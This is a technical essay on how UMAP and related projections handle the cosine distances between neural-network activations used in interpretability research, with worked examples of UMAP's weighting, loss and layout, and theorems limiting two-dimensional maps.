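# Whether UMAP and similar projections preserve the cosine distances used in interpretability

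## Cosine distance, activation trajectories and two-dimensional maps

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For language models, the data are mostly activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token (a word or a fragment of a word) or for one whole input. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) examined models with 12 to 64 layers and activations of 768 to 5,120 numbers each.

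Researchers can't look at a 5,120-dimensional space directly, so they often pass activations through a projection, a method that gives each high-dimensional point a position on a two-dimensional map. They then read clusters, gaps, distances and paths from the map. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is a common projection, and cosine distance is a common way to compare activations in the original high-dimensional space. How well the map reflects cosine distance matters whenever someone measures on the map and reports the result as a fact about the model, such as that its internal state drifts further in one kind of conversation than in another.

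### Comparing activations by direction

An activation can be treated as a point in the original space or as an arrow to that point from the origin (the all-zero vector). The arrow has a direction and a length, called its norm. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so the norm tends to grow with depth. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) gives this growth as the reason for comparing states from different layers by direction alone, since a comparison that included the norms would reflect the growth rather than the content.

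According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes a concept as a direction in its activation space, and the magnitude along that direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. If so, Euclidean distance combines differences in which concept is present with differences in how strongly it is present. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) gives this as a reason to use the angle instead.

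Some experimental evidence also favours direction over norm. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), rotating one component of the residual stream disrupted a model's output far more than shrinking it did. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder, which express an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The standard kind scores features by an inner product, which depends on norm as well as direction, and the other scores them by cosine. Some features of the standard kind had no close counterpart in the cosine-scored version. These fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms as on the quarter with the smallest. The factor was 4.7 for the cosine-scored version.

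However, norms also carry information, which a map would omit even if it preserved every cosine distance. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) presents evidence that a vector's norm encodes how deep a word sits in the grammatical structure of its sentence, though it offers this as a working hypothesis for one type of normalisation layer. *FinerCut* (2024), a paper on removing layers from language models, points out that two vectors with the same direction but different norms have an angular distance of zero, so the measure can treat dissimilar outputs as identical.

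### The two distances, with numbers

For two vectors u and v,

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the norm of u. The fraction is the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors, so cosine distance runs from 0 (same direction) through 1 (right angle) to 2 (opposite directions). Angular distance is θ itself, the arccosine of the fraction.

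Angles of 10, 20 and 60 degrees give cosine distances of about 0.015, 0.060 and 0.5. Doubling the angle from 10 to 20 degrees roughly quadruples the distance because, for small angles, cosine distance is close to θ²/2, with θ in radians. This squaring affects every calculation that adds or divides cosine distances.

A simple identity connects cosine distance to straight-line distance. Divide each vector by its norm, so that both have length 1, and call the results û and v̂. Then

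‖û − v̂‖² = ‖û‖² + ‖v̂‖² − 2 û · v̂ = 2 − 2 cos θ = 2 × cosine distance.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use the identity to give a geometric meaning to their measure of how far a simulated character drifts during a dialogue. The identity also means that angle, straight-line distance between unit vectors and cosine distance always rank pairs in the same order, although the ratios between distances differ. Compared with a pair 10 degrees apart, a pair 20 degrees apart is twice as far apart by angle, almost twice by straight-line distance and almost four times by cosine distance.

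### Trajectories, path length and decay

A model processing a text produces a grid of activations, one for each token at each layer. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) defines two kinds of change, between adjacent layers at one generation step and between adjacent steps at one layer. A trajectory is any ordered series of activations from such a grid.

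A trajectory across layers follows one token through the network. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) compared layers in this way by angular distance and found that the deeper layers are mostly similar to one another, except for the last layer, which differs from the rest. A trajectory across tokens stays at one layer and follows the model as it generates text. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) stores this trajectory as a matrix whose first row is the final-layer activation at the last token of the prompt, with one further row for each generated token. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses coarser points, averaging activations over each response in a conversation, and tracks these averages from turn to turn as a sign of "persona drift", a gradual departure from the model's usual assistant character.

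Some studies of conversations use vectors from a separate text-encoding model instead of activations. Luo and Laban do this, as do Ko and Geiping (2026) in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. The same geometry applies to their trajectories, but the vectors describe the text a model wrote and reflect its internal state only indirectly.

Path length is the sum of the distances between successive points of a trajectory. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) computes it with Euclidean distance and compares it with net displacement, the distance from the first point to the last. Displacement divided by path length gives directness, which is 1 for a straight path and near 0 for one that ends close to where it started. Even in the original space, these quantities need careful interpretation, because a longer text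 has more steps, which in itself makes its path less direct. After Gjølbye and colleagues removed the effect of text length, harder problems were associated with more direct trajectories in programming, mathematics and logic, although they had at first appeared to produce less direct ones.

A sum of cosine distances is a poor measure of a trajectory's length because cosine distance violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If a trajectory turns steadily through 60 degrees in six steps of 10, its cosine distances add up to about 0.09, although the direct cosine distance between its endpoints is 0.5. The sum approaches zero as the steps get smaller. With angular distance, the path length is 60 degrees regardless of step size.

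In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at the boundaries between its numbered reasoning steps on school mathematics problems, and measured the distances between them in the original space. For correct solutions, the cosine distance was 0.72 from step 1 to step 2, 0.19 between the last two steps, and 0.35 from the last step to the answer marker. The move from step 1 to step 2 was 3.8 times as large as the move between the last two steps by cosine distance, but only 2.1 times as large by Euclidean distance (170 against 80). Most of that gap arises because cosine distance is proportional to the square of Euclidean distance for vectors of equal length, and the square root of 3.8 is about 1.9.

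Decay rate describes how fast a distance or similarity to a reference point shrinks along a trajectory. If the quantity starts at s₀ and follows s₀e^(−λt) after t steps, the decay rate is λ, which can be calculated from two readings as λ = ln(s₀/s_t)/t. Changing the units doesn't affect λ, because they cancel in the ratio, but switching from angular to cosine distance does, so a reported decay rate means little unless the distance is specified. For example, if a small angle to the reference halves at every step, the cosine distance falls to about a quarter of its previous value, so λ is about 0.69 for angular distance and 1.39 for cosine distance.

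### Four projections

Researchers use pictures partly because a long list of pairwise distances is hard to take in. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) uses a linear projection instead of token-by-token cosine similarity, on the grounds that the latter gives no coherent low-dimensional summary of an entire trajectory. Four methods recur in this literature.

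**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. A two-dimensional PCA map projects the original points onto the plane that keeps as much of their variance as possible.

**Multidimensional scaling (MDS)** starts from a table of distances between all pairs of points and places the points on a map so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. Given Euclidean distances, classical MDS produces the same picture as PCA.

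**t-SNE** converts distances into probabilities that heavily favour each point's nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on a map so that their distances there give similar probabilities. This is meant to keep near neighbours close together, but it only weakly constrains the distances between remote points.

**UMAP** builds a graph by linking each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space. It then arranges the points on the map by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. It too is designed mainly to keep neighbours together.

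Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, class PCA and MDS as global methods and t-SNE and UMAP as local ones. They compare the data to planets and moons. A global method places the planets correctly but may crowd the moons together, while a local method shows which moons belong to which planet but only needs to keep the planets far apart. They report that earlier local methods tried to reproduce the values of short distances. But distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be almost identical, and matching them often failed to keep the right points together, so researchers largely gave up on raw distances and tried to preserve neighbours instead.

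### Four meanings of "preserve"

The statement that a map preserves the structure of the data can mean at least four different things.

- **The same neighbours.** The points closest to A on the map are the points closest to A in the original space.
- **The same order of distances.** If A is closer to B than to C in the original space, it is closer to B on the map.
- **The same ratios of distances.** Every distance on the map is the original distance times one fixed constant.
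- **The same angles about the origin.** Two points that lie 30 degrees apart as seen from the origin of the original space lie 30 degrees apart as seen from the origin of the map.

A map that preserves all ratios between distances also preserves their order, and one that preserves their order also preserves neighbours, but the converses do not hold. A map can preserve every distance and still change angles about the origin, because those angles depend on where the origin is. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a right angle at the origin. Adding 10 to every coordinate leaves the distance between them unchanged but reduces the angle to about 5 degrees. PCA normally starts with a shift of this kind, subtracting the average of the data.

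Each common reading of a map relies on one of these properties.

| Reading | What the map must keep |
|---|---|
| These activations belong to one cluster | The same neighbours |
| A is closer to B than to C | The same order of distances |
| This trajectory is longer than that one, or twice as long | The same ratios of distances |
| The distance to the starting point halves every five steps | The same ratios of distances |
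| Cosine similarity to a reference, computed from map coordinates, fades at a given rate | The same angles about the origin |

A map that preserves the order of distances can still change which of two trajectories is longer, because path length is a sum of distances and the order of individual distances does not determine the order of their sums. Suppose one trajectory has steps of 3 and 3, for a length of 6, and another has steps of 1 and 4, for a length of 5. A map that turns distances of 1, 3 and 4 into 1, 2 and 8 keeps their order, but on it the first trajectory has length 4 and the second has length 9.

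*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies UMAP to vectors that describe how a model responds to small changes in its training data. It warns that two or three dimensions cannot accurately reflect a high-dimensional geometry, so it bases its analysis on large-scale patterns that depend on which points are near each other, both on the map and in the original space.

### The question, and the cosine setting

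How well does a UMAP map preserve the cosine distances between activations, and in which of the four senses? One apparent shortcut is to set UMAP to use cosine distance, as *The Shape of Addition* (2026) did when reducing 2,560-dimensional activations to two dimensions.

UMAP, however, involves two distances. The setting controls the input metric, which determines each point's neighbours in the original space. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) describes distance on the map as the Euclidean distance between the points' new positions, and it stays Euclidean whatever the input metric. Choosing cosine therefore does not guarantee that distances on the map are proportional to the original cosine distances, or even in the same order.

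The choice of input metric can change the picture. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) describes a swirl that appeared when UMAP was run on differences between word vectors with Euclidean distance, and that vanished with cosine distance. A reader cannot tell from the pictures alone which is closer to the original space. Scaling every activation to length 1 first, as Specht and colleagues do, does not remove the problem. Euclidean distance selects the same neighbours as cosine distance for unit vectors, but the step from those neighbours to positions on the map still needs to be checked.

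## What UMAP does with a cosine distance, step by step

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) gives each link in the nearest-neighbour graph a weight between 0 and 1. With the usual starting layout, the layout phase uses only this graph, so a cosine distance can affect the map only through the links and their weights.

### Finding the neighbours

For each activation, UMAP looks for the k other activations at the smallest cosine distance, D, from it. The user sets k with the n_neighbors parameter, which is 15 by default. The software saves time with an approximate search, which can miss a true neighbour.

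This step discards nearly all the distances. A set of 10,000 activations has about 50 million pairs, and with k = 15 at most 150,000 of them (0.3%) get a link. For the rest, the graph shows only that neither point is among the other's k nearest, so it doesn't distinguish a pair that just missed getting a link from a pair that points in opposite directions.

### Turning distances into weights

For each activation i, UMAP takes the distance to its nearest neighbour, ρ_i, and subtracts it from the distances to all k neighbours. It divides what remains by a local scale σ_i and converts the result into a weight:

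weight from i to j = exp(−(D − ρ_i) / σ_i)

The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1. UMAP chooses σ_i by numerical search so that the k weights sum to log₂(k).

When k = 3, the weights must sum to log₂(3) ≈ 1.585. If an activation's neighbours are at cosine distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 (angles of about 8 to 14 degrees), subtracting the smallest distance, 0.01, leaves 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The weights are then 1, x and x², where x = exp(−0.01/σ). They sum to 1.585 when x ≈ 0.414, which gives σ ≈ 0.0113 and weights of 1, 0.414 and 0.171.

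A second activation has neighbours at cosine distances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, or angles of about 26 to 46 degrees. Subtracting 0.10 leaves 0, 0.10 and 0.20. The equation for x is the same as before, so the weights are also the same, but σ is ten times as large.

| Neighbourhood | Cosine distances | ρ | σ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0113 | 1, 0.414, 0.171 |
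| Loose | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.113 | 1, 0.414, 0.171 |
| Remote | 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.0113 | 1, 0.414, 0.171 |

The remote activation is more than 60 degrees from everything else in the data, yet its links are as strong as those in the tight neighbourhood. In general, multiplying all the distances around a point by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves its weights unchanged. The weights preserve only the relative spacing of distances within one neighbourhood, for example that the third neighbour's distance exceeds the nearest's by twice as much as the second's does.

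The weights also don't preserve the order of distances across neighbourhoods. A pair 0.10 apart in the loose neighbourhood has a weight of 1, while a pair 0.02 apart in the tight one has a weight of 0.414.

McInnes and colleagues rescale distances on purpose. They assume that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, and they attribute differences in spacing to how distance is measured at each place on the surface. They accept that this gives every point its own measure of distance, and that these measures may be incompatible. For activations, the assumption can remove information a researcher wants, such as whether a model's states are ten times as spread out in one condition as in another.

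The numbers above follow the published formula, but the software counts each point as its own first neighbour, so a setting of 3 neighbours leaves only two others (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021, *On UMAP's true loss function*). This changes the weights slightly, but the tenfold factor still cancels.

Replacing cosine distance with angular distance would make little difference here. Each activation would keep the same neighbours, and the weights in the tight case would become 1, 0.39 and 0.19.

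### Merging the two directions

Being a near neighbour isn't mutual. The remote activation's nearest neighbour may have many closer points of its own, in which case the link runs only one way. UMAP merges the two directions into one weight:

v = p + q − pq

where p is the weight from i to j and q is the weight from j to i, with a missing link counted as 0. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) explains the formula in terms of probability: if p and q are the chances that each link exists, v is the chance that at least one of them does.

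Weights of 0.414 and 0.171 combine to 0.514. If either weight is 1, the result is 1, so the remote activation keeps a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour even if that neighbour has no link back. The merged graph no longer shows which of the two points had the other on its list, or whether both did.

### From weights to positions

On the map, UMAP measures the Euclidean distance d between two points and converts it into a similarity:

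w = 1 / (1 + a d^(2b))

UMAP uses the same constants a and b for every pair of points. It sets them by fitting this curve to one that equals 1 up to a chosen distance, min_dist, and then falls off exponentially. McInnes and colleagues give defaults of a ≈ 1.929 and b ≈ 0.7915, while *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2025) gives 1.58 and 0.89, probably because the values of min_dist differ. With the second set of constants, similarity is 0.97 at a map distance of 0.1, 0.39 at 1, 0.03 at 5 and 0.01 at 10.

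This formula has no counterpart to ρ_i or σ_i. UMAP divides by the local scale when it builds the graph and never multiplies by it afterwards, so the layout phase cannot distinguish the tight neighbourhood from the loose one.

UMAP's published objective is to minimise a loss that compares v with w for every pair:

loss = −Σ [v log w + (1 − v) log(1 − w)]

The first part pulls linked points together and the second pushes points apart. Each pair's term is smallest when w = v. If UMAP could minimise each pair's term separately, neighbours with weights of 1, 0.414 and 0.171 would lie at map distances of 0, 0.94 and 1.88, which are in the same proportions as the distances left after subtraction (0, 0.01 and 0.02). The published loss would therefore preserve some local geometry, although the tight, loose and remote neighbourhoods would all look the same.

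To reduce the loss, UMAP moves points in small steps. Differentiating the two parts shows how far a pair moves, before UMAP applies the weight and the step size:

pull = 2ab d^(2b−1) / (1 + a d^(2b))

push = 2b / (d (1 + a d^(2b)))

With Islam and Fleischer's constants, the pull falls from 1.09 at a map distance of 1 to 0.18 at a distance of 10. The push falls much faster, from 0.69 to about 0.002. The push is therefore almost zero for a pair that is already far apart on the map, and neither formula includes the pair's original cosine distance.

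Calculating a push for every pair would take too long for large datasets, so UMAP uses a sample. In each pass over the graph, it visits a link with a probability equal to its weight and pulls the two linked points together. It then pushes one of them away from randomly chosen points, 5 by default. Most of these will be non-neighbours because most pairs are, but UMAP doesn't check their distances in the original space.

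### The loss that the sampling produces

Damrich and Hamprecht worked out what this sampling does on average. In the published loss, the push between two points has a weight of 1 − v, which is 1 for any pair without a link. With sampling, the effective loss becomes, up to a constant factor,

effective loss = −Σ [v log w + ((d_i + d_j) m / 2n) log(1 − w)]

where n is the number of points and d_i is the total weight of all the links at point i (not a distance). The new factor follows from counting. In one pass, UMAP selects links starting at point i about d_i times, and each time it has about an m/n chance of pushing i away from a given point j. A link, by contrast, gets two chances to pull i and j together, one from each end. Since d_i is usually close to log₂(k), the push becomes very weak in large datasets.

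The formula applies exactly to a slightly altered UMAP in which both points move when one pushes the other. In the standard software, only one point moves, and Damrich and Hamprecht prove that the average update then does not minimise any loss. They found no qualitative difference between the maps from the two versions.

For a given pair, the effective loss is smallest when

w = v / (v + (d_i + d_j) m / 2n)

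If two points are not linked, v is 0 and so is the target similarity. If they are linked and the push is weak, the target is close to 1 whatever the weight. In effect, UMAP reproduces a graph in which each pair is either linked or not.

In the k = 3 example with 10,000 activations, the repulsive weight is about 0.0008, and the targets for weights of 1, 0.414 and 0.171 become 0.999, 0.998 and 0.995. The matching map distances are about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 instead of 0, 0.94 and 1.88, so even the farthest of the three neighbours has a target position almost on top of the point.

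However, the result depends on n. With 100 activations and k = 15, the repulsive weight is about 0.2, and links with the same three weights have targets of 0.84, 0.68 and 0.47, so the weights matter more. But McInnes and colleagues warn that with fewer than 500 points, the approximate neighbour search and the random sampling can produce poor layouts.

### Two tests of the yes-or-no account

Damrich and Hamprecht drew 1,000 points evenly from a flat ring and used UMAP to map this already two-dimensional data into two dimensions. They used the original positions as the starting layout and ran 10,000 passes, so UMAP could have reproduced the data perfectly by leaving every point in place. Instead, it squeezed the width of the ring almost to a line. The default start and number of passes gave a similar result. This happens because the effective loss gives every linked pair a target similarity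 near 1, so neighbours on opposite sides of the narrow band collapse together.

They also ran a version of the test that started at the minimum of the published loss. They replaced the graph weights with similarities calculated by applying the map formula to the original positions, so v equalled w for every pair. UMAP still moved the points, and the published loss rose from about 225,000 to 332,000. This time the ring became wider and developed bends that were not in the data. Every pair was now linked, so the repulsive weight was about 0.5, which lowered the target for close pairs and raised it for distant ones.

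Their second test used the cosine metric on real data about gene activity in cells from embryos of the roundworm *C. elegans*. They first reduced the data to 100 dimensions with PCA, and they set k to 30. The published repulsive weight averaged 0.9999, but the largest effective one was only 0.0043. The effective loss fell during the run, as expected, while the published loss rose for much of it.

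Damrich and Hamprecht then inverted the weights, so that each activity profile was linked most strongly to the farthest of its linked neighbours and most weakly to the nearest. The map looked much the same, and they thought it was, if anything, better because it was more compact. The main structures also stayed visible when they set all the weights to 1, shuffled them or replaced them with random numbers, although shuffling split up one type of cell.

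Damrich and Hamprecht compared these maps by eye on a single biological dataset, so the test does not show that weights never matter. But the result matches what the effective loss predicts, and the derivation of that loss does not depend on the type of data. For a large set of activations, the cosine metric therefore affects the map mostly by determining which pairs are linked. The size of the cosine distance between two linked activations has little effect.

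### Points that are not neighbours

UMAP does not link most pairs of points on a map. Lambert, de Bodt and colleagues (2022), in *SQuadMDS*, describe the consequence for both UMAP and t-SNE, which tend to treat all sufficiently dissimilar points as equally dissimilar. If neither pair is linked, two activations at a cosine distance of 0.4 have the same target similarity, zero, as two at 1.6. UMAP still has to place these points, and their positions depend on three things.

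**Repulsion** sets the general spacing. Islam and Fleischer showed this by adding a small constant to the repulsive force while leaving the attractive force unchanged. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the gaps between clusters widened as they raised the constant. The digits had not changed, so the width of a gap on the map is weak evidence of how different two clusters are in the original space.

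**Chains of linked points** hold the map together. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C can't drift far apart, even if they aren't linked directly. But because the target similarity is about the same for every link, a chain's length on the map depends more on its number of links than on the cosine distances they span. Ten links across a tight region can therefore cover about as much of the map as ten links across a loose one, which affects any path length measured on the map. If no chain connects two groups, the graph contains no information about how far apart they should be.

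**Initialisation**, the layout from which UMAP starts, strongly affects the final layout. The usual choice is a spectral layout, which derives coordinates from the main patterns of connection in the graph. It arranges groups by how well connected they are, but it cannot recover the distances that UMAP discarded in building the graph. A PCA start uses the original coordinates, so it adds information from outside the graph, but that information concerns variance rather than angle unless the researcher has first scaled every activation to the same length.

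McInnes and colleagues wrote that UMAP arguably preserves more large-scale structure than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, attributed this advantage to UMAP's more informative starting layout. According to Damrich and Hamprecht's summary, Kobak and Linderman showed that t-SNE also captures more of the large-scale structure when it starts from a similar layout.

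Islam and Fleischer measured the effect over 100 runs with each kind of start. They shifted, scaled, rotated and reflected the maps to fit one another as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch, where 0 is a perfect fit. For MNIST, the average mismatch was 0.13 with a PCA start and 0.78 with a random one. For a collection of newsgroup posts, it was 0.05 and 0.24, so the effect varies considerably between datasets.

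Random starts do badly because the pull between neighbours weakens with distance on the map. If two neighbours start at opposite ends, UMAP may never bring them together. Starting from PCA avoids much of this. It also makes runs agree with each other, but that agreement isn't evidence that the map is accurate, because every run begins from nearly the same arrangement.

### What the settings and the random seed change

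The n_neighbors setting changes the graph itself. A low value limits the graph to fine detail and tends to break it into disconnected pieces, while a high value shows broader structure but averages away small features. McInnes and colleagues tested UMAP on points scattered at random through a cube. The data had no clusters or curves, but UMAP maps made with few neighbours appeared to have structure. They note that this problem shrinks as the sample grows.

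By contrast, min_dist, which McInnes and colleagues call "an essentially aesthetic parameter", affects the map but not the graph. It changes the curve that converts map distance into similarity, which controls how tightly points can pack together. A researcher can therefore use it to alter every distance on a map without changing the data, the neighbours or the weights.

Changing min_dist can have little effect. When Islam and Fleischer lowered it from 0.1 to 0.0001 on MNIST, the clusters barely became more compact. Changing b directly had a much larger effect. As they reduced it from its default to 0.4, the clusters moved apart and some split. In further tests, they traced the splitting to the altered pull, while the altered push only made existing clusters tighter. They caution that the new clusters may be real subgroups or fragments of a single group.

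The random seed affects the neighbour search, the small amount of noise in the starting layout and the sampling. Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on the *C. elegans* data with seven seeds. The final losses were almost identical, but the maps differed visibly. Some loops were open in one map and closed in another, and groups of cells changed places. A low loss therefore does not identify one correct arrangement. Compared with these differences between seeds, the map with inverted weights looked very similar to the original.

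UMAP is more stable when it maps only a sample of the data. McInnes and colleagues compared maps of subsets with a map of the full data, using a million measurements of blood cells. With a subset of only 5%, UMAP's average error per point was already lower than any that t-SNE achieved. This supports using UMAP to find broad groupings in large samples, but a stable layout can still distort the original distances.

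### densMAP and later refinements

Some variants of UMAP try to restore some of the information it removes. One is densMAP, which Narayan, Berger and Cho introduced in *Assessing single-cell transcriptomic variability through density-preserving data visualization* (2021). They had observed that UMAP spreads out dense regions and contracts sparse ones, as expected if every neighbourhood gets the same total weight. According to Damrich and Hamprecht, densMAP adds a loss term that encourages the density around each point on the map to match the density in the original space. In the k = 3 example, this would give the loose neighbourhood more room than the tight one.

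*Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) covers densMAP and a version of UMAP that trains a neural network to produce the map. Damrich and Hamprecht derived the effective loss for the neural-network version too. Its repulsive weight has a different formula, but their conclusion about the yes-or-no graph still holds.

Density is a single number for each point, so restoring it does not recover the point's distances to its individual neighbours or directly constrain the distance between two remote points. Uneven density is also not the only source of distortion, since UMAP squeezed Damrich and Hamprecht's ring even though its points were evenly spread.

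Islam and Fleischer have since found that, at full step size, the pull between close neighbours overshoots. Two linked points closer than about 1.07 on the map move past each other and end up farther apart than before. UMAP avoids this by reducing the step size to zero over the run. When they kept the step size constant on MNIST, the average map distance between neighbours rose from 0.56 to 1.71. The distance between two linked points therefore depends partly on how the step size changes during the run.

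Even with the normal schedule, the standard deviation of those neighbour distances was 1.70, three times the average. The effective loss gives the target for each link separately, but a point with many neighbours can't be on top of all of them at once, and some linked pairs end up far apart. The yes-or-no graph is therefore UMAP's target, and the finished map reproduces even that graph imperfectly.

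Islam and Fleischer also tried strengthening the long-range pull, which reduced the average mismatch from 0.78 to 0.49 when randomly started MNIST maps were compared with each other or with the PCA-started map. They conclude that UMAP's objective favours a common overall layout, but that the weak long-range pull often prevents UMAP from reaching it. A more consistent layout would still come from a graph that contains no cosine distances between distant activations.

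## Theorems on how much distance two dimensions can hold

UMAP discards distances by design, but any method that draws many points on a plane has to lose some. Several theorems limit how well even the best map can preserve distances. They cover different kinds of data, and some imply less about activations than their wording suggests.

### Equidistant points

Points that all lie the same distance apart are the hardest data to map. A plane can hold three such points, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but not four. In general, n equidistant points need n − 1 dimensions.

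In high-dimensional spaces, unrelated vectors are nearly equidistant. The cosine between two random directions in D dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. In 2,560 dimensions, that is about 0.02, so cosine distances are typically 1 ± 0.02 and angles are within a degree or so of 90. Among 10,000 random directions, the most extreme cosines between any two are about ±0.11.

Real activations need not be random. For example, the cosine distances Sun and colleagues measured between reasoning steps were well below 1. The random case models activations that have nothing in common, which may make up only part of a dataset.

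### The packing bound

Suppose a map places n points so that no two are closer than 1 unit, and let M be the greatest distance between any two. Draw a disc of radius 1/2 around each point. The discs don't overlap, because their centres are at least 1 apart, so their total area is nπ/4. Now choose any one of the points. Every other point lies within M of it, so all the discs fit inside one disc of radius M + 1/2. Comparing the areas gives

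nπ/4 ≤ π(M + 1/2)², and therefore M ≥ (√n − 1)/2

On a two-dimensional map of 10,000 equidistant points, the largest distance between points is at least 49.5 times the smallest, although the ratio is 1 in the original space. The proof uses only the points' positions on the map, so it applies to UMAP, t-SNE and PCA with any settings. It also applies to any equidistant subset of a dataset, so if 100 activations in a larger collection are equidistant, the largest distance among them on the map is at least 4.5 times the smallest.

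Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, use a bound of this kind to argue against two-dimensional maps of gene activity. In their supplement, the bound grows with the square root of n. Text versions of the article that print O(n) appear to have lost the root sign. Growth in proportion to n can't be right, because 10,000 points in a 100 by 100 square grid have a ratio of largest to smallest distance of only 99√2, or about 140.

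The ratio depends only on the closest and farthest pairs, but projection also distorts typical distances. If a map spreads the points evenly over a disc, the standard deviation of the distances between them is about 47% of the average. For straight-line distances between random directions in 2,560 dimensions, it is about 1% of the average. Nearly all the differences in distance on such a map therefore come from the projection. A trajectory that jumps between unrelated activations has steps of almost equal length in the original space, but some will look much longer than others on the map.

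### How many dimensions would be enough

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of dimensions that is enough for any dataset. For any n points and any error ε up to 1/2, there is a map f into k dimensions such that, for every pair u and v,

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

provided that k is at least C ln(n)/ε², where C is a constant. The usual proof projects the points onto k random directions and rescales the result. For a single pair, the chance of an error above ε falls exponentially as k grows. There are about n²/2 pairs, so k has to grow with the logarithm of n for all of them to succeed at once. The number of dimensions in the original space doesn't enter the formula.

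The lemma bounds the error in squared distances. For activations scaled to length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so the lemma also bounds the error in cosine distance.

Chari and Pachter write that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would require at least 1,842 dimensions. This number equals 8 ln(10,000)/0.2², which the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees is enough for any 10,000 points, but a particular dataset may need far fewer. One that lies in a plane needs only two. The number also depends on the proof. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) states the lemma with a constant of 12 instead of 8, which gives 2,763 dimensions, more than the 2,560 that some models' activations have.

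To show that two dimensions are too few, one needs a lower bound. Snoeck and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Larsen and Nelson that some sets of n points need a number of dimensions that grows with log n, whatever method produces the map. The packing argument gives a weaker but concrete figure for equidistant points. With volumes in place of areas, it becomes

M ≥ (n^(1/k) − 1)/2

If 10,000 equidistant points are projected with an error of at most 20% in squared distance, the greatest projected distance can be at most √(1.2/0.8), or about 1.22, times the smallest. The inequality then requires at least 8 dimensions. The true minimum is between 8 and 1,842. The lower bound, not the figure of 1,842, proves that two dimensions are too few for these points.

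### Keeping only the neighbours

Snoeck and colleagues studied whether a low-dimensional map can achieve even the weaker goal of keeping neighbours together. They start from a graph that links neighbouring points. A map preserves the graph at level α if there is some distance r such that

- any two linked points are less than r apart, and
- any two unlinked points are at least αr apart.

At α = 1, a reader could recover the graph from the map by linking every pair closer than r. At α = 0.5, unlinked points may be closer together than some linked ones, but no closer than r/2. The definition places no other restriction on unlinked points.

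Using one value of r for the whole map is stricter than requiring the map to preserve each point's nearest neighbours, since a map could preserve them while using a larger scale in one region than another. But it is close to what UMAP optimizes for, because UMAP converts map distance into similarity with the same curve everywhere.

Snoeck and colleagues give the example of a star, a graph in which one central point is linked to many others that have no links to each other. A plane map at α = 1 can't represent a star with six outer points. Seen from the centre, at least two of the six must be within 60 degrees of each other, so the distance between those two is no greater than the longer of their distances to the centre. Both of those distances are less than r, so the two outer points are also less than r apart and would appear to be neighbours. At α = 0.5, a packing argument like the one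 above limits the number of outer points to 25.

The main theorem shows that hard graphs are the rule. For nearly all graphs on n points, the map needs at least

(ln n − 2 ln 2) / (2 ln(8/α))

dimensions, even if it may use any kind of space in which distances obey the triangle inequality. For 10,000 points and α = 1, the bound is only 1.9. It refers to doubling dimension, which measures how many balls of half the size it takes to cover a ball. By this measure, the plane has dimension 3, because covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius, and 7 lies between 2² and 2³. The bound therefore excludes a plane only for graphs with more than about a million points.

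For maps in ordinary Euclidean space, a separate theorem gives a much larger number. At α = 1, nearly all graphs on n points need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or about 666 for 10,000 points. However, "nearly all" counts every possible graph equally, and in a typical graph each point is linked to about half of the others. With 10,000 activations, that would mean about 5,000 neighbours each, whereas UMAP's default is 15.

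Snoeck and colleagues also treat sparse graphs in which every point has the same number of links. When that number is fixed, the required number of Euclidean dimensions grows at most in proportion to log n, rather than n. Their lower bound for 10,000 points with 14 links each is about 1.6 dimensions, which again doesn't rule out a plane. The star argument, however, rules out an exact plane map at α = 1 for most such graphs, because a point's neighbours in a random sparse graph are rarely linked to each other. In real data, a point's neighbours are often linked, which makes the graph easier to draw.

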